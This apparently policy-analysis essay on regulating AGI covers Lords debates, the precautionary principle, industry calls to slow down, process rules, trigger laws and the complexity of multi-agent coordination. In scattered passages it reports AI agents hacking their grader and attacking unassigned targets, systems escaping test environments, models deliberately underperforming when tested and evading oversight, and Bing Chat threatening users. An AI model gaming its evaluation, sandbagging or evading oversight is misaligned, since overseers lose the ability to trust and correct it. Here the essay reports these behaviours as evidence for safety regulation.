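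Supporters cited treaties to show that governments can agree on international rules. Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lord Clement-Jones the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones told the chamber that every country signed the protocol within two years, but it took effect in 1989 and was not universally ratified until 2009. Both treaties followed observed harm. Chemical weapons had killed soldiers and civilians for decades, and scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. So although the treaties are good evidence that rival states can cooperate, they give little reason to expect cooperation before anything has gone wrong.

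Baroness Harding of Winscombe had a better precedent. In the early 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only about two days, a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed that they should not experiment on embryos older than 14 days. The rule has lasted 40 years, so a country can settle a limit before the technology reaches it. However, any inspector can check a 14-day limit, whereas Russell could not say where the limit for AI should go. Even the embryo rule took six years to become law, from Warnock's report in 1984 to the statute in 1990.

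Several peers accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones called one "highly desirable" but did not expect it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking with colleagues at two national AI institutes, thought it would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel agreed that moratoriums would not work. Lord Markham pointed out that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though building them requires enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and worried most that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first.

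Hunt had asked for an international halt, so Markham's objection applies only if other countries refuse to join or if they cheat. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had partly answered it three weeks earlier. The most advanced AI depends on scarce chips, which a few machines make and companies install in enormous data centers, so governments have places to monitor. These requirements make al-Qaeda an unlikely developer of superintelligence, but they give less assurance about a large state with its own data centers.

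The doubters still wanted new laws. Neville-Jones wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they are working on, and companies that use AI to report on it and submit to audits. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AGI, including whether to compel companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, Britain's public testing body. On February 3, according to Hansard, he also asked for an expert commission on superintelligence. Hardly anyone who spoke in the Lords argued for waiting until the harm appeared, so the main dispute was about which measures would work.

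British ministers said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, for instance in a hospital or a bank. Lord Leong warned that without a shared scientific understanding Britain risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". Clement-Jones replied that regulating at the point of use lets developers of general-purpose AI avoid oversight. His objection is reasonable for loss of control, because a system that escapes during testing never reaches the point of use.

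### The precautionary principle

Much of this dispute is about the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. In its usual version, known as the weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The best-known wording, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, quotes an even milder version from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that regulators need not hold back just because the proof of harm is inconclusive. Few people would object to that, but it only removes one excuse for doing nothing and leaves the legislature to choose what to do.

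The strong form reverses the burden of proof. If an activity might do significant damage, nobody may carry it out until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Thierer attacks this version, and some AI proposals come close to it. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the Lords about a statement, with more than 100,000 supporters, calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is scientific and public consensus.

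Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no directions at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids every option, including regulation. A ban on training frontier models might prevent a loss of control, but it might also delay a cancer drug or give the lead to a government that cares less about safety. Nobody can rule out these harms, so the principle would forbid the ban too.

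Sachs (2011) replies that the strong form can give practical guidance, and uses US chemicals law as his example. A legislature can avoid the paralysis by reversing the burden of proof only for one kind of product, as it does for new medicines, rather than for every choice it makes itself. It then needs a separate reason for singling out that product. A drug company knows which trials it has to run, but Russell could not say what evidence would show that an AGI was safe. A developer would therefore have no way to meet the burden, and the licensing rule would in effect ban AGI.

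Sunstein also proposed a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Druzin and colleagues explain that it covers potentially catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For these risks, regulators may leave a large margin of safety and act on less evidence that the harm is probable, but they should choose the least costly way to achieve their goals.

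Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of AI risk, argue that nobody can justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If they are right, this is the kind of risk for which Sunstein allows precaution. Skeptics can still argue that a particular restriction would be illegitimate or make matters worse, but they can't dismiss precaution merely because the probability is unknown.

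Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's principle would justify regulating AI now. The principle probably justifies inexpensive, reversible measures such as compulsory testing, but it gives much less support to a worldwide ban. A legislature can identify the least expensive way to reach a goal without knowing how much the goal is worth, and the paralysis returns when both regulating and not regulating could lead to catastrophe, as Markham thought they could.

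### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors in Hong Kong, go further and argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI's existential risk. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and they think this has made it a general principle of international law. They say the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to meet the principle's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage".

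They then have to show that the principle requires action and does not merely allow it, and for this they rely on court rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring activities on the deep seabed must take precautions where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously. The human rights route matters because human rights courts can hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find another international court with jurisdiction over a dispute about AI.

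The article's footnotes contain much of the case against this duty. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in the treaty before it. At least one scholar thinks the principle applies only to the environment under general international law. None of the favorable rulings was about AI. The duty is therefore better seen as a proposal for how courts should develop the law than as a description of current law.

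A more modest claim in the article is better supported. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted dangerous AI products could cite this ruling in its defense if a trading partner complained.

### Tiny probabilities and the actual estimates

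Another objection is that this reasoning could justify any law, because even a tiny chance of a large enough harm seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Suppose a legislator counts 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future. Removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then be worth as much as saving 10,000 lives, and anyone could demand a law against a threat they had invented. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

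The usual reply is that the estimates in dispute are far higher than one in a trillion. The median forecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%. Fairfax told the Lords that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* attributes a similar figure to an Anthropic colleague who had just resigned. Even a 0.38% risk would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future generations. Lord Strasburger said that a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

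This is a good answer to the charge that the probabilities are tiny, but it does not make them reliable. The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to all of them. The numbers also change as people repeat them. Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Druzin and colleagues say that just over a third of researchers gave odds of 10% or more, and their footnotes cite two different surveys.

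Legislators can guard against invented threats without setting a minimum probability by requiring what the seabed tribunal called plausible indications, such as a mechanism that experts can describe and tests in which parts of it appear. AI systems that escape a test environment meet that standard. Very small probabilities of disaster also tend to cancel out, because every law has some small chance of causing one.

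### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei, whose company builds frontier models, argued for early action in his essay of September 12. He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve AI's capabilities, though not stop training new models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them.

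Amodei's plan has three parts. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access to a company that its employees have. Anthropic promised to provide this access regardless of what its rivals did. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that this might require antitrust waivers. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, adds that these global talks might include a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement.

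Others had made similar calls that summer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry on September 8 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same access, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

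Amodei is closer to the evidence-based camp than these headlines suggest. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that detailed safety law would also have been premature in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew what form the risks would take, so the law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He called for mandatory testing and for government power to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, only after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how serious the cyber risk was. He still opposes stricter measures for dangers that have not yet emerged.

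Amodei bases his case for slowing down on misbehavior that researchers have already seen and on his prediction that AI will soon be able to do great damage with it. Russell wanted binding rules three years earlier, on much less evidence. The European Union's experience gives some support to both men. Its AI Act was already in draft when large language models became important, and lawmakers had to add a new section for them. Amodei could take this as proof that early laws fail to anticipate the technology they need to cover. Russell took it as a reason to set up an agency that can change the rules quickly. His seems the better lesson, because lawmakers at least had a bill to amend.

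### Whether company leaders want rules for their own benefit

Warnings about AI from the head of an AI company invite suspicion because they can serve the company's interests. Quartz described an earlier warning from Amodei as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Saying that a product could threaten humanity also advertises its power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Rules can burden small rivals more than large companies. An agreement among leading companies to slow down could protect their position, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

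One answer is that people with much less to gain say similar things. Russell is an academic, and Coxon gave up his job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

The race also gives a sincere company leader a reason to ask for regulation. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, but if a law slows all of them, none falls behind. Amodei says in a January 2026 essay, quoted by Lockwood, that competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". A leader who cared only about profit might ask for the same law, so it is more useful for a legislator to look at who benefits from each provision than to speculate about motives.

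Some of Anthropic's proposals would clearly constrain Anthropic. Outside testers would examine its models, and the government could block their release. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Other requests deserve more suspicion because they would help large developers even if AI turned out to be harmless. Antitrust waivers would let the largest developers agree on how fast to compete. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's companion to the June essay, would also have federal law override state law on the safety functions it covers, although it wants the override to be "surgical". Congress could require the testing and refuse the waivers and the override.

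## The case for laws that gather evidence or wait for a trigger

Compulsory testing also appeals to legislators who cannot tell whether AGI would be dangerous, because the tests would help them find out. People who take this view think weak evidence is a reason to require better evidence by law, and many would add a trigger law.

Waiting does not solve the evidence dilemma, because some of the missing evidence will not arrive by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the dilemma partly to gaps in the science and partly to secrecy. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did in internal tests, but outsiders often do not. Competition discourages companies from delaying a release to run more tests, and because other people bear much of the harm, companies have less reason to look for it. The report recommends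 no policies, but a legislature could address the secrecy by requiring developers to disclose more.

### Why the existing evidence is biased

AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence on AI risks is biased as well as thin. If they are right, a legislature that acts only on what researchers have already shown will keep missing the same kinds of danger.

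One bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody was hurt. Microsoft patched the problems but did not publish a report on the choices that had led to them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler stereotypes remain in its choice of words and are harder to detect. Ren and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many benchmarks meant to show whether AI systems are harmless instead mainly reflected how capable the systems were.

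A record of success can mislead when a failure would be the first of its kind. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. The example is weaker support for acting without evidence than it first appears, because the warnings existed but no one had both the power and the will to act on them.

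Casper and colleagues also worry about industry money in AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta ranked among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Most of the computer science professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla studied had at some point worked for, or accepted funding from, a large technology company. To show how an industry can exploit doubt, Casper and colleagues quote three pleas for more evidence and ask readers to guess their sources. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047. The exercise is clever but proves little, since an honest scientist with weak evidence would say much the same.

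All these biases hide harm, but other biases can exaggerate it. A frightening test result, for instance, attracts attention and can serve as advertising. Measurement by people independent of the developer would help with both problems.

### Rules about process

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because process rules improve that understanding.

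This distinction helps with the dispute over training compute. Compute is a crude measure of danger, so a ban based on it could be a serious mistake. If compute only determines who has to register a model with the government, a mistake only creates some unnecessary paperwork.

The paper proposes 15 objectives, most of which would make developers document something. None depends on which risk a legislator believes in, so the same rules could produce evidence about both biased algorithms and loss of control. The table lists six of the objectives and their status in February 2025 in the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared: Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

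| Objective | Fully in place in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers register frontier systems, even ones they do not release | China, EU, South Korea |
| Independent assessors report on a system's risks | None |
| Developers monitor and report on a system's effects after release | EU |
| Developers document how they would shut a system down | None |
| The law protects whistleblowers | China, EU |
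| Courts can compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers | None |

Letting courts compare developers' risk records is the least familiar of these ideas and one of the most useful. Without a duty to document risks, a company may be safer in court if it never writes down its concerns. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. If every frontier developer had to keep risk records and a judge could compare them, poor records would count against a company. People who, like Adam Thierer, would leave AI mainly to the courts have reason to support this duty, because plaintiffs need evidence.

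Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their objectives are burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This shows that the largest companies can meet them, though it is little evidence that smaller ones can. Another complaint is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering it.

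That is a good answer, but it overstates how clearly process can be separated from substance. For example, requiring an independent assessment before release amounts to a ban if no qualified assessor is available.

### The dispute with Bommasani and colleagues

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published a statement that asked for a high evidentiary standard and set four milestones. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. The first, for example, was a classification of AI's risks, which the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks described in published research, had arguably already provided.

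They also object that five of the statement's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the 17 added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

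The two groups have since moved much closer on substance. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, the follow-up to the statement, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) accept Casper's central point that policy should help generate evidence. They also want governments to help researchers form a scientific consensus, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. Such a consensus would be useful as long as no law had to wait for it.

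The authors should have disclosed their ties, because a policymaker who knew about them might have read the statement differently. But the ties are a poor guide to what the authors later recommended. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which favors requiring AI companies to publish more about their systems.

### Evidence before anyone is hurt

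California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The *California Report* treats prediction as legitimate evidence, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. It relies on modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparisons with earlier technologies.

The best historical example for this case is climate change. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

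The internet shows what happens when designers leave safety until later. Academics were already calling for better computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained after he was convicted, because the internet had grown around its early design.

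These examples support forecasting in general more than they support forecasts about AGI. The predictions about bombs and the climate relied on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of whether an AGI would escape human control. The climate warning also turned out to be right, and a fairer test would include dangers that experts predicted but that never came.

Oil and tobacco companies had good evidence of harm well before they admitted it. The more convincing lesson from this is a narrower one, that a legislature has reason to demand a company's internal findings and have outsiders check them, even without a theory of AGI.

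### How a trigger law works

A trigger law goes further than gathering evidence by setting in advance what a government will do with that evidence. The idea comes largely from "if-then commitments", which Holden Karnofsky explained in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are.

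Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Turned into a statute, it would have five parts:

1. The law names the ability. In this case, the model could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
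2. The law describes the test. Ideally, researchers would compare how often such people succeed with and without the model. Because that would mean making real weapons, they have to use safer substitutes.
3. The law says who runs the test. Under the voluntary commitments, developers do most of this themselves. A legislature could give the job to independent auditors or to a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute.
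4. A positive result starts the duty. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both may not release the model or even store it.
5. The law sets a date for reviewing the trigger. Karnofsky does not propose one, but the *California Report* advises policymakers to plan for changes both to a threshold's value and to what it measures.

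Testers can start with a simple test, asking the model questions about chemistry and biology. If it does worse than a person working without advanced AI, it is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert, and the testers may be able to stop there. If it does well, they can check whether it helps volunteers complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps. All these tests are approximate, so Karnofsky recommends a "buffer", meaning that the duty begins when results suggest the model is close to having the ability, before anyone has proved that it has it.

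A trigger is politically attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who expects the triggering ability soon also expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never appear expects to pay for little more than the tests. A trigger also avoids much of the difficulty of defining AGI.

### What companies have done with the idea

When Karnofsky wrote in September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind. All three provided for pausing a model's release or development if the protections were not ready. Sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated their frameworks in 2025.

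Some of these triggers have had an effect. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that even the best models probably could not do what his example describes. The *California Report* recounts that by May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Anthropic acted without waiting for an attack or even a conclusive test, so the buffer worked as intended. But this came only eight months after Karnofsky's essay, in which he had imagined that regulation based on such commitments might be practical in about two years.

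Together, the frameworks form a weak system. They differ on where the thresholds are, how often companies test and what follows a bad result, which in some cases includes deleting a model's weights and in others only a pause. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, they typically set no numerical limit on risk. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, and the *International AI Safety Report* found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

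That decision matters a great deal for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has a "critical" rating for cybersecurity. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, a critical rating meant halting further development until safeguards met a matching standard. How strict such a rule is depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system was close to building a more capable model. If every company had such a clause, one defector could release them all. A statute would solve this problem among companies in the same country but not between countries.

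*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have governments address the international problem by signing an agreement with its own trigger. The AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide when AI was too close to loss of control. One reader of the proposal complained that this postponed the crucial details. The complaint is fair, because governments would be promising to stop without knowing when the promise applied.

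### How a trigger can fail

Legislators may set the trigger too high. Another reader of the treaty proposal asked whether its plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related point with a hypothetical rule from 2020, under which developers would have paused if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued.

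Nobody had adopted that rule, and deception in a laboratory test may do no harm, so the change of attitude may be partly reasonable. Still, people can get used to warning signs one at a time. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Writing the trigger into a statute would at least force legislators to vote openly to change it.

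Tests may also miss a dangerous ability. A model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with better instructions or more tools, and developers can improve it after release. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. When testing for weapons advice, skilled testers can compensate by working hard to draw out the model's best performance. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that is good at evading oversight may also evade the test. Triggers are therefore least reliable for the danger that most worries people who want AGI laws.

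Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A trigger law therefore needs some rules that apply before there are any test results, such as a requirement to isolate models during tests.

A developer that wants to avoid the duty has an incentive to make its model score low. It could give the model poor instructions, withhold useful tools or train it to do badly on questions the developer knows are coming. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bases its thresholds on public benchmarks, which would make this training easier. Independent testers would be harder to fool if they had full access to the model and kept their questions secret.

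Disclosure does not prevent harm by itself. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, and they continued to cast doubt on the science. The *California Report* concludes that transparency is necessary but not enough, and that outsiders must verify what companies say. Even verified information protects people only if somebody acts on it, so a regulator would need the power to delay or block a release.

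Finally, a trigger may start a duty that nobody can meet. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that nobody had found a reliable way to stop users from talking a model out of its restrictions, and that there was no guarantee of finding one by any particular date. The *International AI Safety Report* found that such attacks succeeded less often by the end of 2025 but still at a relatively high rate. If a model crossed the threshold before researchers solved the problem, its developer would have to withhold it indefinitely. Legislators should decide whether they would accept such a ban before they vote for a trigger law.

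## Why cooperation between machines is hard, and what follows for AGI

A trigger law costs little while the triggering ability is far away. One reason to think that AGI is far away is that researchers still struggle to make autonomous machines cooperate. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Researchers struggle to make autonomous machines cooperate.
2. An AGI would need to be able to cooperate.
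3. So AGI is a long way off.
4. So laws aimed at AGI should be cautious.

This version is a reconstruction and does not come from any one writer. The roboticist Jeremy Straub's case in The Conversation does not depend on failures of cooperation. *Stifling artificial intelligence* comes closer. It proposes a "threshold ability test" that regulators would use to judge when worry about AI has become justified, and warns against acting before then. But its threshold is when AI competes with the human mind, not when machines can work together.

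The argument is still worth testing because a mathematical theorem supports its first step, and most forecasts about AGI have no such support.

### What gets in the way

A standard test problem called Dec-Tiger shows how partial information makes it harder for a team to coordinate. As *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes it, two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent can listen for the tiger but has a 15% chance of hearing it behind the wrong door. If their errors are independent, the agents will hear it behind different doors about a quarter of the time. If they could share what they heard, they would be 97% sure when their reports matched and would know to listen again when they didn't. An agent that cannot communicate is only 85% sure after listening once, and must also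 guess what its partner is about to do.

Agents that know the same facts can still choose incompatible conventions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Neither convention is wrong, so making each driver more skilled would not by itself have helped.

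In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains why this difficulty isn't visible when one planner controls everyone. A planner that steers both cars only has to find an arrangement that works. If two arrangements are equally good, it can pick either, but two separate drivers may pick different ones.

Agents can establish a convention by practicing together, but learning in a team is difficult. When the team does badly, it is often unclear whose action caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. An agent's teammates also change as they learn, so behavior that used to work may stop working. A common shortcut is to train each agent as if the others were part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only if the others have stopped learning.

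Some agents never get to practice together. An agent from one company may have to deal with an agent from another that it has never encountered, perhaps with only a split second to decide.

These are all problems of coordination, where the agents want the same result. If their interests partly differ, they also need a reason to trust each other's promises. Machines may be better than people at making promises that others can trust. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits itself to erasing private information, whereas a person cannot forget at will. But a machine that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, so this ability could increase extortion as well as agreement.

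### The planning problem

Researchers study coordination under partial information with a model called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For a team of m agents, it consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions and a set of possible observations for each agent
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ
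- the probability O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′) that the agents then receive observations o₁ to oₘ
- a reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) that the whole team shares
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the task lasts

A plan for one agent gives an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. A joint plan contains one such plan for each agent, and the best joint plan has the highest expected total reward. Someone who knows the whole model may work out the joint plan in advance, but each agent has to carry out its part using only what it has observed itself. The agents share the same reward, so the model leaves out conflicts of interest.

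The number of possible plans grows very quickly. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and two possible observations. An agent takes its first action before observing anything, its second after one of two observations, and its third after one of four sequences of two observations. A three-step plan must therefore specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, and the two agents together have 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint plans.

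*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula for the number of plans. With A actions, O observations and h steps, one agent has A^((O^h − 1)/(O − 1)) plans, and a team of n similar agents has that number raised to the power n.

| Steps | Situations each agent must plan for | Plans for one agent | Joint plans for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
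| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 billion billion |

The difficulty comes from the agents' separate observations as well as from the number of plans. A single planner who saw both agents' observations and chose both their actions would have even more plans, about 4.4 trillion at three steps. But it could start from the last step, find the best pair of actions for each possible history, and work backward, weighing only about 1,100 options. Separate agents can't do this, because the best action for one of them after hearing the tiger on the left depends on what the other would do after each thing it might have heard.

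Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved how hard this makes the problem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared at a conference in 2000. They showed that deciding whether any joint plan has an expected total reward of at least K is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

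It follows that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is proven, whereas many similar results depend on unproved conjectures. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. The same question is solvable in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the state of the world. It is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial information, which probably means exponential time in the worst case.

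The proof starts with a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, which asks whether a huge square grid can be covered with given types of tile while obeying rules about which may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that break the rules for adjacent positions. Like suspects questioned in separate rooms, neither knows which position the other received, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid beforehand. Anyone who could always find the best joint plan could therefore also solve the puzzle.

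### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the hardest cases, and many real tasks are much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies classes of problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. One feature it examines is independence, where one agent's actions do not change another's part of the world, as with two rovers exploring separate craters. It also gives two algorithms that find the best plan in polynomial time for useful classes of task in which the agents try to reach a goal.

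A team can also settle for a good plan instead of the best one, but *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* notes that even guaranteeing a plan close to the best is NEXP-complete. When that paper appeared, approximate methods could already handle hundreds of agents, but without any guarantee of quality. So the theorem does not prevent machines from coordinating well on most of the tasks they meet, though it gives buyers and regulators a reason to test teams of agents on unusual cases, since good average performance may hide a bad failure.

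The biggest limitation is that the agents in the model cannot send each other messages. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages and showed that the problem becomes much easier if sending them carries no penalty. First, agents with a shared goal lose nothing by telling each other everything they observe, because they can still achieve any result they could have achieved by saying less. Second, once they share all their observations, the team can be treated as one agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single agent. If the combined observations reveal the state of the world, it can be solved in polynomial time.

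Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and they admit that communication is rarely free in the real world. If messages may have a cost, the problem is NEXP-complete again. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty in the problem classes they studied.

AI agents running in the same data center come much closer to free communication than two robots pushing a box, the example Bernstein and colleagues use. A robot may have to stop pushing to talk, whereas a software agent can send its notes immediately, although reading them uses computing time and takes up some of the limited text that a model can consider together. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination to remain hard mainly where agents cannot exchange information properly, because the situation is too complex, time is too short, or the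 information is private. Agents that can talk and want the same thing can easily choose a convention, because one can announce what it will do and the others can fit in.

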